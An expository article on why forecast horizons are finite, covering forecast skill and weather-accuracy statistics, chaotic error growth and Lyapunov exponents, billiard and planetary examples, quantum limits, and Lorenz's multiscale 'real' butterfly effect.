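# Why prediction horizons are bounded: error growth, simplified models and the limits of long-range forecasts

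## What a prediction horizon is

A prediction horizon is the point beyond which a forecast stops being useful, either because its error is larger than its user can accept or because the forecast is no more accurate than an average of past cases. Almost every forecast has a horizon, which is some days ahead for the temperature in a particular town and centuries ahead for eclipses. Meteorologists, ecologists, mathematicians and philosophers have studied why horizons fall where they do and how far they could be extended with better measurements, better theories or more computing.

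### Laplace's intellect

In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic description of prediction with no horizon. He imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that is vast enough to work out what follows. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

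Laplace cited astronomy as evidence that people could make a little progress toward perfect prediction. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted its return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace wrote that observation confirmed this.

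But Laplace thought the human mind would stay "infinitely removed" from the intellect in his thought experiment, and went on to argue for probability. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and the only difference is our ignorance. Probability expresses partly that ignorance and partly what we do know. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that the amount of computation simulation needs and the errors of simplified models together limit prediction. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), he complains that popular accounts take the demon for Laplace's conclusion when it was a straw man. "Straw man" is a little strong, since Laplace plainly believed in the determinism behind the demon. But Lawrence usefully divides what the demon needs into the laws, the data and the computation, and perfect prediction fails if any of them is missing.

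### Lead time, baseline and skill

The lead time of a forecast is how far ahead of the moment of forecasting the predicted event lies. A forecast on Monday of Thursday's high temperature has a lead time of three days. The baseline is the forecast available without any current information, such as a base rate or, for weather, the average for that place and date over past decades, which meteorologists call climatology. Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than the baseline, and a common way to compute it is

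skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

so that a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0. A forecast that loses to the 30-year normal is "essentially useless", in the words of Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, a page of course notes. As the lead time grows, error climbs until the forecast holds no more information than the baseline, and there it levels off. This levelling off is saturation.

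The prediction horizon is then the lead time at which the error passes a stated tolerance, or at which skill reaches zero. These two times can be far apart, since a forecast too inaccurate to help a farmer may still beat the seasonal average. *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2013), a philosophical paper, makes much the same distinction between two senses of "unpredictable". In the first, any bundle of similar starting states spreads out wider than the accuracy someone wants. In the second, knowing the system's state long enough ago does not change the probability of finding it in any given state now.

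Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, list three things that must be specified before anyone can say how far ahead something can be predicted: something to check the forecast against, a way of scoring the match, and a tolerance for error. They note that a margin of 2°C might be good enough for general use but useless to a grower whose crop depends on precision. The terms vary between fields and within them. Wesselkamp and colleagues call the point of failure the "forecast limit" and use "forecast horizon" for the whole period a forecast covers. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, use "forecast horizon" for the point of failure.

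### One forecast, from a day to a year ahead

Take the forecast that most people check, the daily high. The UK's weather service, the Met Office (2026), compared its forecasts for March to May 2026 with observations at around 120 sites:

| Quantity | Accurate if within | One day ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily high | 2°C | 95% | 77% |
| Daily low | 2°C | 86% | 59% |
| Wind speed | 5 knots | 90% | 81% |
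| Wind direction | 22.5 degrees | 89% | 63% |

Someone who wants a five-day forecast to be right four times in five can rely on it for wind speed but not for the high temperature. Someone who accepts three times in four can also rely on it for the high, but still not for the low or the wind direction. Accuracy also varies by season. For the previous winter, the Met Office put five-day accuracy for highs at 74%, just under three in four. These percentages don't measure skill, because they don't show how often the seasonal average alone lands within 2°C.

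American records do include the baseline. Rose and Floehr checked nearly 200 million forecasts of daily highs from ten providers in *Analysis of High Temperature Forecast Accuracy of Consumer Weather Forecasts from 2005-2016* (2017). By 2016 the typical error was about 3°F one day ahead and 5°F five days ahead. Using the seasonal average as the forecast gave an error of about 6°F in summer and nearly 12°F in winter. If 9°F is a fair middle value for the year, skill was roughly 0.67 at one day and 0.44 at five. At nine days the forecasts had only recently become slightly better than the seasonal average.

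The horizon also depends on location. The Washington Post analysed a year of US National Weather Service forecasts, up to March 2024, counting a forecast as right if it was within 3°F. Forecasts were usually right four days ahead in Richmond, Virginia, according to Axios' *Richmond's weather forecast is usually correct 4 days out* (2024). Axios' *Chicago's unpredictable weather forecasts* (2024) gives two days for Chicago and a full week for Florida. Florida's horizon is probably longer partly because its climate is steady, which makes the 3°F tolerance easier to meet. Predicting the seasonal average would also do well there, so a long horizon measured by tolerance doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts have much skill.

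Beyond about ten days, forecasters can still make useful predictions if they forecast averages over longer periods or wider areas. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) describes forecasts at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Forecasters there can predict the temperature at a precise place on a specific day only a few days ahead. They can predict with some skill whether a whole week will be warmer or colder than normal over a wide area three to four weeks ahead, and the monthly average sea temperature in parts of the tropical Pacific up to a year ahead.

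These are horizons of skill, and they depend on a strict test. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, used an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and scored its whole spread of outcomes against what happened. The horizon was the lead time at which the ensemble's average score was no longer better than climatology's by a statistically significant margin. For instantaneous values at single grid points, the horizon was 16 to 23 days. Very little skill remains near the horizon, and Buizza and Leutbecher concede that few users may be able to exploit it.

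A forecaster predicting the high in a named town on a named date a year ahead has little to use except the seasonal average. Forecasters can give a narrower range for the average temperature of the whole planet over the whole year. The Met Office's *2026 outlook* put it between 1.34°C and 1.58°C above the 1850–1900 average, a range of about a quarter of a degree. The World Meteorological Organization's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) gives a range of 1.3°C to 1.9°C for each year from 2026 to 2030. But a narrow range does not prove skill. The Met Office estimated that each of the previous three years had probably exceeded 1.4°C, so a guess that 2026 would be similar would have come close to the same answer.

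### Where the error comes from

Wesselkamp and colleagues write a forecasting model as a rule applied over and over:

next state = M(present state, outside influences, parameters) + process error

Here M is the model, the parameters are its fixed numbers, such as a growth rate, and the process error is the error the model introduces at each step. This line shows most of the ways a forecast can fail.

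Initial-condition error is the gap between the true present state and the state from which the forecast starts. In weather forecasting, it arises because stations are some distance apart and thermometers are imperfect. Model error comes from faults in the model's rules, either a wrong parameter or a process that the modeller left out or described badly.

The equation has no term for limited computation, because that limit concerns whether anyone can run M at all. A forecaster may know the rules and still be unable to apply them in full detail before the event happens. The European Centre's ensemble of 2012–13 had 51 members and a grid spacing of about 32 km for the first ten days, then about 64 km out to day 32. A coarser grid needs less computation but misses smaller features of the weather, so limited computation causes model error.

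Events outside a model can also limit its forecasts. Every real model covers only part of the world and has to assume something about the rest, unlike Laplace's intellect, which takes in the entire universe. A weather model may leave out volcanoes, and a forecast of a fish population may leave out government decisions about fishing. Errors from such omissions need not grow gradually, so a weather forecast can be excellent until the day a volcano erupts.

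Petchey and colleagues tested several of these errors in a simulated animal population. They ran a simple population equation, the Ricker model, in a chaotic setting and treated the result as the truth. Then they ran it again with deliberate mistakes and treated that as the forecast. The correlation between the two started near 1 and fell to near zero within 30 generations. It fell sooner with a larger mistake in the growth rate (model error), the starting population (initial-condition error) or the rate at which the environment was changing (an outside influence). Adding random births and deaths to the true population caused an early, steep drop. The test was generous because the forecast used the right equation throughout, which ecologists in the field rarely have.

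### Intrinsic and practical limits

A practical limit is how far ahead we can predict with the models and data now available, while an intrinsic limit is how far ahead we could predict with a near-perfect model and near-perfect data. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes a 1982 passage in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz treated these limits as bounds on predictability, with the instability of the atmosphere setting the upper bound and the skill of current forecasts setting the lower one.

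The practical limits on prediction change over time. The Met Office's *How accurate are our public forecasts?* reports that the four-day forecast is now as accurate as the one-day forecast was 30 years ago. Rose and Floehr found that the typical error in five-day temperature forecasts in the United States fell from about 7°F to 5°F in twelve years.

Intrinsic limits are harder to estimate, because a forecast's measured accuracy always depends on the particular model used. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026), a paper on electricity supply, makes this point and estimates the limit from the past record alone. That limit applies to forecasts made from that record, and forecasts that draw on other information could be more accurate. Wesselkamp and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers test a model against its own simulations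 instead of the real world. This method assumes that the model has no error, so the estimate is only as good as the model's resemblance to the real system.

The "near" in "near-perfect" matters because, as Petchey and colleagues point out, a fully deterministic system is perfectly predictable to anyone with perfect knowledge of its parameters and starting state, like the intellect Laplace imagined. No forecaster has that knowledge, but forecasters can ask how much further ahead each improvement in their knowledge lets them see. The answer depends on how the errors grow.

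### Three shapes of error growth

In a random walk, independent errors accumulate but partly cancel. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by 1 each day at random, and the best available forecast is no change. The average squared error grows by 1 each day, so the typical error after *t* days is the square root of *t*, which is 2 after four days and 3 after nine.

An error in estimated speed makes the position error grow linearly. If a ship travels 1 km a day farther than its navigator believes, the estimated position is off by 4 km after four days and 9 km after nine.

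In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average, whereas the ship's error grows linearly. Lorenz gave the example of a 1°C temperature error that doubles every four days. It reaches 4°C after eight days, which most people would tolerate, and 32°C after twenty. Real forecasts never get that bad, because saturation stops the doubling. Even in an American winter, using the seasonal average as the forecast typically gives an error of only 12°F, or less than 7°C.

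To compare the three, let each error be 1 on the first day, let the exponential one double daily, and set the tolerance at 10:

| Growth | Error on day *t* | Day 4 | Day 9 | Error reaches 10 | If all errors were ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | √*t* | 2 | 3 | day 100 | day 10,000 |
| Linear | *t* | 4 | 9 | day 10 | day 100 |
| Exponential | 2^(*t*−1) | 8 | 256 | between days 4 and 5 | between days 7 and 8 |

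Making the errors ten times smaller multiplies the random walk's horizon by a hundred and the ship's by ten. Under exponential growth, the same reduction adds about three and a third days, however long the original horizon was. Errors in real chaotic systems grow less regularly. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, stresses that the exponential rate is an average over very long times for very small errors, and that an actual error may stop growing for a while or even shrink.

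All three horizons in the table are finite, and only one involves chaos. The pendulum is Smith's example of a system in which a small error in the starting state grows slowly, if at all. But suppose someone measures the pendulum's length slightly wrong and predicts its swings using a period of 2 seconds when the true period is 2.002 seconds. After 500 swings, which take less than 17 minutes, the prediction is off by a full second. That is half a period, so the prediction puts the weight on the left when it is on the right.

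## How small errors grow in chaotic systems

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but almost any two states that start close together move apart exponentially until they are no more alike than two states picked at random. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. It doesn't require randomness or complicated rules, and one of the simplest examples is based on repeatedly doubling a number.

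### The doubling map

The doubling map is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part if there is one, and repeats both steps on each result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2 (1.2 without its whole part), 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. Suppose a forecaster measures the start as 0.301 instead. After three steps the forecast is 0.408 and the true value is 0.4. After six steps they are 0.264 and 0.2, and after eight they are 0.056 and 0.8.

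In binary, doubling a number moves the point one place to the right, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Dropping the whole part then deletes the digit that has just crossed the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011, and then 0.11. Each step removes one digit of the starting number and moves the next one to the front.

A forecaster who knows the first 30 binary digits of the starting value has measured it to about one part in a billion. Thirty steps later, all of those digits are gone, and the current value depends entirely on digits the forecaster never measured. The forecast is then no better than the baseline for this map, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A measurement a thousand times more precise supplies about ten more digits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so it extends the forecast by about ten steps.

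If the rule only doubled the number, the error would double at each step, but so would the number, and a forecast that began 1% off would stay 1% off. Dropping the whole part keeps the number below 1 while the error continues to grow. Other chaotic systems also combine stretching, which separates nearby states, with some kind of folding, which keeps them within bounds.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

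The doubling map multiplies every small error by 2, but most systems multiply errors by different amounts in different states. Mathematicians therefore use the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, which is the average exponential rate at which tiny differences between two states grow. For a rule that turns one number into the next, λ is the average of ln |slope|, where |slope| is the factor by which the rule multiplies a tiny gap at each point. The doubling map has a slope of 2 everywhere, so its λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

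If the initial error is ε, then after a time *t* the error is roughly

error = ε × e^(λ*t*)

The horizon *T* is the time at which this error reaches the tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

λ*T* = ln(Δ ÷ ε)

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ ÷ ε)

For the doubling map with an initial error of 2⁻³⁰ and a tolerance of 1, this gives the 30 steps found above. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* (2013) uses it to compare the orbits of planets. On regular orbits, errors grow only as a power of time.

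Better measurement helps little because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds only 2.3/λ to the horizon. If the tolerable error is 1,000 times the initial error, doubling the horizon requires reducing the initial error to a millionth of the tolerance. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe these as logarithmic returns. Accepting a final error ten times larger also adds only 2.3/λ. Halving λ would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system that the forecaster usually cannot change.

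### How Lorenz found the effect

In the *9th Dennis Sciama Memorial Lecture*, the physicist Tim Palmer points out that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had come across sensitive dependence at least 50 years before Lorenz, while studying three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Lorenz came across it when he restarted a computer simulation from printed figures, which had fewer decimal places than the computer held in memory, and the new run drifted away from the old one. According to *The coyote who found chaos* (2026), he checked the printout and the punched tape, restarted the program and saw the same thing again.

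Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, presented a much simpler example, a layer of fluid heated from below, which he reduced to three equations:

d*X*/d*t* = 10(*Y* − *X*)

d*Y*/d*t* = 28*X* − *Y* − *XZ*

d*Z*/d*t* = *XY* − (8/3)*Z*

*X* is the strength of the circulation, *Y* is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and *Z* measures how unevenly the temperature changes with height. Lorenz's computer took about a second per step, and Ellen Fetter handled many of the computations. The oscillations in the circulation grew slowly until about step 1,650. After that, the circulation reversed direction at seemingly irregular intervals, even though the equations contain nothing random.

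Lorenz then listed the successive peaks of *Z* and plotted each one against the next. The points lay on a single curve that rose and then fell, so the height of one peak was enough to predict the next. Someone who had never seen the equations could have made forecasts from the curve. But the curve was steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, so each predicted peak had a larger error than the one before. Lorenz idealised the curve as a close relative of the doubling map, in which a number below one half is doubled and any other number is replaced by twice its distance from 1. Under this rule, a small error exactly doubles at every step.

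He conceded that he had inferred this from a computed run of limited length and had not proved it. He concluded that no method can predict the atmosphere beyond a certain lead time without perfect knowledge of its current state. He wrote that this lead time could be "a few days or a few centuries".

Lorenz suggested two ways to find out how long small errors take to grow. One was to run pairs of simulations from nearly identical starts and time how long they stayed alike. The other was to wait until the real atmosphere returned to a state that observers could not tell apart from an earlier one. If different weather followed the second time, no method using those observations could have been right both times. This argument doesn't depend on a model of the atmosphere, and Lorenz noted that it holds whether or not the atmosphere is deterministic. The drawback is that a close match may never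 occur, because the atmosphere has so many possible states.

The paper attracted little attention at first. Lorenz did not use the word "chaos" in 1963, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*.

### Pinball, billiards and air

The prediction horizon is easy to calculate for a ball that bounces off round objects. Jeffrey Heninger calculated it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, as part of an argument that even a superintelligent AI would face limits. His pinball machine has three round discs of radius *R* = 2 cm at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed.

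Suppose two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disc is curved, its surface faces slightly different directions at the two points they hit, and those directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. After the bounce, the angle between the balls' paths is twice that. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d* with these measurements, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

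An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m in the ball's position, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit a disc in the centre would miss it. If a machine could position the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the prediction horizon would be about six bounces. Making the machine ten thousand times more precise, down to the width of an atom, would add fewer than six more.

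Fivefold growth is a conservative estimate. Heninger assumes the launch speed is exact, and he uses the growth for a head-on hit, although errors grow faster after a glancing one. He also leaves out the small gap between the paths before the bounce. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, include that gap in a similar calculation. Their formula would give sixfold growth here and a horizon of 10 or 11 bounces.

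Errors grow so fast that forces normally ignored begin to matter. The best-known calculation of this is by the physicist Michael Berry. Anecdote's *the billiard ball example* (2007) traces it to a 1978 paper and notes that the book *The Black Swan* retold it. In the version repeated by the engineering company Siemens, predicting a billiard ball's ninth impact requires accounting for the gravity of someone standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for a single electron at the edge of the universe. This is more plausible than it sounds, because with the ball size and spacing that Albrecht and Phillips use for billiards, each collision multiplies an error by about 70, so 56 collisions multiply it by about 10¹⁰³.

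By the same kind of calculation, the distant electron would completely change the paths of air molecules at room temperature after about 60 collisions. A molecule in air collides about a billion times a second, so this takes less than a ten-millionth of a second. Even if a molecule's path is as fixed as Laplace thought, nobody could calculate it for long without accounting for particles throughout the universe.

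### The planets

The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them grow much more slowly. Until the 1980s, astronomers generally accepted that the solar system was stable, and the longest realistic simulation of all the planets covered only 44 centuries. In *Is the Solar System stable?*, Laskar (2012) describes how he simulated longer periods by averaging out the planets' motion along their orbits, which left equations for the slow changes in the orbits' shape and tilt. A computer could then advance in steps of 500 years instead of half a day, and cover more than 200 million years in a few hours.

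Using averaged equations of motion, Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the inner planets, including Earth, have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed the figure in 1992 without averaging, as *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) recounts. In Laskar's example, an error of 15 metres in Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million km, the distance from Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. At that rate of growth, measuring the starting position to 15 millimetres instead of 15 metres would extend the horizon by 30 million years.

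In a system with a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, a small error grows by only 0.02 per cent over a thousand years. That is why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead even though the solar system is chaotic. Knowing only that a system is chaotic, we can say little about its prediction horizon until we compare its Lyapunov time with the lead time of interest.

Outside influences also shorten this horizon, though astronomers disagree about which ones matter. In *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, Kaib and Raymond (2024) simulated 100 copies of the solar system backward in time, after shifting each body by up to 2 cm. They set the horizon at the point where the spread in the eccentricity of Earth's orbit (its departure from a circle) reached 10% of the average. The horizon was 77 million years with the Sun, the planets and Pluto, 67 million with five large asteroids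 added, and 62 million with passing stars as well.

Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, repeated the test with a model that included the Moon's effects and the slight flattening of the Sun. In more than 400 simulations, passing stars made no difference to Earth's orbit over the past 56 million years. Their result is probably the better guide for that period, because Kaib and Raymond left out both effects and said that more sophisticated models exist. Zeebe and Hernandez put the limit of reliable calculation at about 50 million years. Evidence from rocks extends the limit to about 58 million years for the past, but there is no such evidence for the future.

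Astronomers can still calculate a range of possible futures beyond the prediction horizon. Laskar and a colleague ran 2,501 simulations covering 5 billion years, all from starting states consistent with current measurements. In about 1% of the simulations, Mercury's orbit stretched so far that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun.

### Where the formula breaks down

The horizon formula holds only while the error is very small. Lorenz limited his own version to "sufficiently small" errors, because a slope describes how a curve behaves close to one point. Once the true and predicted states are far apart, they lie on different parts of the curve and the slope no longer applies. In the solar system, tenfold growth every 10 million years would make the error in Earth's position ten times Earth's distance from the Sun after 110 million years. Two points on Earth's orbit cannot be that far apart,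 so the growth must stop earlier. The tolerance in the formula must therefore be well below the level at which errors stop growing.

The exponent is also only a long-run average, as Smith stressed. On Lorenz's curve, the growth over ten peaks is the product of the slopes at those peaks, and the slope varies along the curve. Chaotic orbits can look regular for long periods, and *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* calls such orbits "sticky". In a weakly chaotic system, errors may grow only as a power of time before growing exponentially.

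Sometimes measurements are too imprecise even to establish the Lyapunov exponent, λ. *Is the Outer Solar System Chaotic?* examines the giant planets, whose positions astronomers knew to a few parts in 10 million. Some starting states within that margin led to Lyapunov times ranging from 2 million to 230 million years, while others showed no chaos over a billion years.

Errors grow in some directions but not in others. If two pinballs follow the same path at the same speed and one is a millimetre ahead, it stays a millimetre ahead. In other directions, errors shrink. Lorenz calculated that a small region of starting states in his fluid model shrinks to 0.00007 of its volume in one typical circuit, even as it stretches along one direction. A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each of its variables, and the horizon formula uses the largest. This usually works because almost any real error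 lies at least partly in the fastest-growing direction, and that part eventually outgrows the rest. Still, some properties of a system remain predictable for much longer than others. The giant planets' positions along their orbits may be unpredictable beyond about 20 million years, but the orbits themselves are stable for far longer.

Finally, the formula assumes that the model's rules are perfect. A faulty model adds a new error at every step, and each of these errors then grows. Once the initial error is much smaller than the errors from the model, measuring the initial state more precisely barely improves the forecast.

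### When quantum uncertainty sets the limit

According to the formula, a forecaster with perfect rules could predict any distance ahead by making the initial error small enough. The formula doesn't hold in systems where smaller errors grow faster, and some of these have a finite horizon however small the initial error is. Even where it does hold, quantum mechanics limits how small the initial error can be. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is defined, the less precisely its momentum can be. A ball with an exact position would have a completely uncertain speed and direction, so the total error is smallest when position and momentum are both somewhat uncertain.

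Setting ε in the formula to that smallest error gives the longest horizon that any measurement could achieve. Better instruments can help with predictions up to that horizon, but even in principle they cannot extend prediction beyond it.

Albrecht and Phillips did this calculation for four kinds of colliding objects, which they treated as hard balls. They counted the collisions until quantum uncertainty alone makes it unclear what a ball will hit next. The growth figures below follow from their formula:

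| System | Radius of each object | Smallest possible error | Growth per collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m | about 4,250 times | fewer than 1 |
| Water | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 4.6 times | fewer than 1 |
| Billiards | 2.9 cm | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 70 times | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 m | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 5 times | 25 |

The smallest possible error for an air molecule is larger than the molecule itself, so no one could measure it well enough to predict what it will hit next. In a game of billiards, no one could predict more than eight collisions ahead, even in principle.

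Heninger claims that predicting more than 12 bounces of pinball is impossible in principle, because nobody can position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, and quantum uncertainty matters at that scale. But for something as heavy as a billiard ball, the minimum quantum uncertainty in position is about two million times smaller than an atom. If the minimum for a pinball is similar and the error grows fivefold with each bounce, the horizon is about 21 bounces, only nine more than Heninger's limit despite the far smaller initial error. Twelve is more plausible as a limit for real machines, because the ball and discs are made of atoms and their surfaces aren't smooth at smaller scales.

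Albrecht and Phillips go further and argue that all the randomness people successfully describe with probabilities is quantum in origin. They use a coin toss as an example. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, which they attribute to the random motion of molecules in water. In a typical toss, that variation is enough to change the coin's final position by half a turn. They call this a plausibility argument that probably neglects significant factors, and say their reasoning works under some interpretations of quantum mechanics but not all.

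Quantum mechanics does not remove the limit on predicting the pinball's position, although strictly speaking it has no chaos. The Schrödinger equation describes how a system's wave function, its full quantum state, changes over time. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, notes that because this equation is linear, an error in the wave function stays the same size. Laplace's intellect could therefore predict the wave function indefinitely if it knew the present one. But no physical forecaster can observe a wave function directly, and even a perfect prediction of one would not give the pinball's future position. Heninger points out that the ball's wave function spreads with each bounce at the same rate as an ordinary error. Eventually it covers the whole machine and then gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

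*Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) explains why large objects behave chaotically even though quantum effects can suppress chaos. Its example is Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn that tumbles erratically, with a Lyapunov time of about 100 days. If Hyperion were completely isolated, quantum effects would suppress the chaos after about 37 years, and its motion would become more regular. Hyperion's angular momentum is about 10⁵⁸ times Planck's constant, the scale of quantum effects, but the suppression time depends on the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logarithm is about 134, and 134 times 100 days is about 37 years.

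Sunlight falls on Hyperion, so the moon is not an isolated system. Berry calculates that a single photon disturbs its quantum state enough to destroy the quantum effect that would otherwise suppress its chaotic tumbling. He therefore thinks it misleading to say that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty, since quantum mechanics alone would suppress the chaos and outside disturbance restores it. This does not make the tumbling easier to predict, because the photons arrive unpredictably.

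## Why better measurement eventually stops helping

In the doubling map, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same number of steps, so accurate enough instruments would allow a forecast of any length. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that in a fluid with swirls of many sizes, each improvement adds less time than the one before, and the total time added never exceeds a finite limit. He proposed that two states differing by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a limited time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, finds that clause so surprising that he advises reading it a couple of times.

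### How errors climb from small eddies to large ones

Lorenz's three equations from 1963 describe a circulation of a single size, so they cannot show how an error passes from one size to another. A real cyclone is about 1,000 km across and contains clouds, which in turn contain turbulent eddies, or swirls, of many smaller sizes. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz noted that errors in predicting a cyclone's position and strength double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside a cloud faster still.

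Suppose a forecaster knows everything about a cyclone except the state of its smallest eddies. The forecast of those eddies soon becomes no better than a guess. The small eddies push on eddies about twice their size, so the forecast soon goes wrong for the larger eddies too. The error keeps spreading to eddies about twice as large until it affects the whole cyclone.

The time each step takes depends on the eddy's turnover time, which is its size divided by the speed of the flow across it. This is roughly how long the eddy takes to go round once. In the usual version of the argument, an error takes about one turnover time to spoil the forecast of eddies of one size and begin to affect the next.

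### Adding up the turnover times

In three-dimensional turbulence, large eddies pass their energy to successively smaller ones until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns it into heat. Andrey Kolmogorov's standard theory assumes that energy flows through every size at the same rate. An eddy of size ℓ and speed *u* has energy proportional to *u*² and passes it on in about one turnover, ℓ/*u*, so *u*³/ℓ must be the same at every size. Speed is then proportional to the cube root of size, and turnover time to ℓ^(2/3). Physicists usually express this as a spectrum, in which energy is proportional to wavenumber to the power −5/3. Wavenumber is the number of waves per unit of distance, so smaller eddies have higher wavenumbers.

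Halving the size therefore multiplies the turnover time by (1/2)^(2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest eddy takes one unit of time to turn over, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies spoils the forecast of the largest one after

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

*Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (Mailybaev and Moriconi, 2026) gives the general formula. If an eddy's speed is proportional to ℓ^*h*, where ℓ is its size, the turnover times of eddies of successively halved size add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(*h*−1)) turnovers of the largest eddy. In Kolmogorov's theory *h* = 1/3, so the total is 2.7 turnovers. If *h* = 1, which corresponds to a spectrum with a power of −3, speed is proportional to size and eddies of every size turn over in the same time. Each halving then adds a full turnover, so the total has no limit.

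The table applies both spectra to a flow whose largest eddies are 1 km across. The horizons are in turnovers of those largest eddies.

| Size at which the error starts | Halvings from 1 km | Horizon with a −5/3 spectrum | Horizon with a −3 spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 125 m | 3 | 2.28 | 4 |
| 1 m | 10 | 2.69 | 11 |
| 1 mm | 20 | 2.70 | 21 |

*Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) gives typical figures for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where the largest eddies turn over in about five minutes. With a −5/3 spectrum, the prediction horizon for those eddies is about 13 minutes. Measuring every eddy down to 1 mm instead of 1 m would extend that horizon by about five seconds.

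Palmer works out a similar sum for a weather model with perfect observations, where the error comes from treating the air inside each grid box as uniform. Suppose the model forecasts cyclones well for seven days, and errors grow twice as fast each time the boxes halve in size. The first halving extends the forecast to 10.5 days and the second to 12.25, but no number of halvings extends it past 14. The factor of two is illustrative, and Kolmogorov's ratio would give a limit of about 19 days.

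### When the limit disappears

Lorenz based his 1969 calculation of a finite prediction limit on two-dimensional flow. But mathematical results for the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid, suggest that a forecaster with a small enough initial error could predict the flow as far ahead as desired. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, re-examined Lorenz's model with numerical simulations to find out how both could be right.

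They looked at whether the flow is Lipschitz continuous, which here means that the final error is never more than some fixed multiple of the initial error. This property holds when the spectrum is steeper than −3. When the spectrum is shallower, such as −5/3, the property breaks down as the model includes finer and finer scales, and the horizon is finite. This agrees with the sum of turnover times, which also has −3 as its dividing line.

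Leung and colleagues found that the limit also disappears if the model resolves the scales at which viscosity smooths out the flow, though they call this practically impossible for the atmosphere. This exception matters in principle because every ordinary fluid has some viscosity and therefore a smallest size of eddy. Once a forecaster has measured eddies of that size, reducing the measurement error further extends the forecast range only logarithmically, as in an ordinary chaotic system.

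Measuring the smallest eddies more precisely extends a forecast very little. By Bandak and colleagues' figures, the smallest eddies in the lowest kilometre of air are about half a millimetre across and turn over in about 0.02 seconds. If errors in them grow by a factor of *e* in each turnover, measuring them ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 0.05 seconds. Gaining one minute would take more than 1,300 successive tenfold improvements. Even if the errors grew ten times more slowly, it would take more than 130.

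### The "real" butterfly effect

Most people use "the butterfly effect" to mean sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which Lorenz's 1963 equations show. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz meant something stronger, an absolute limit on how far ahead anyone can predict certain fluids with many scales of motion. The phrase comes from the title of his 1972 talk, where he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. As Palmer points out, the talk was an informal account of Lorenz's 1969 results.

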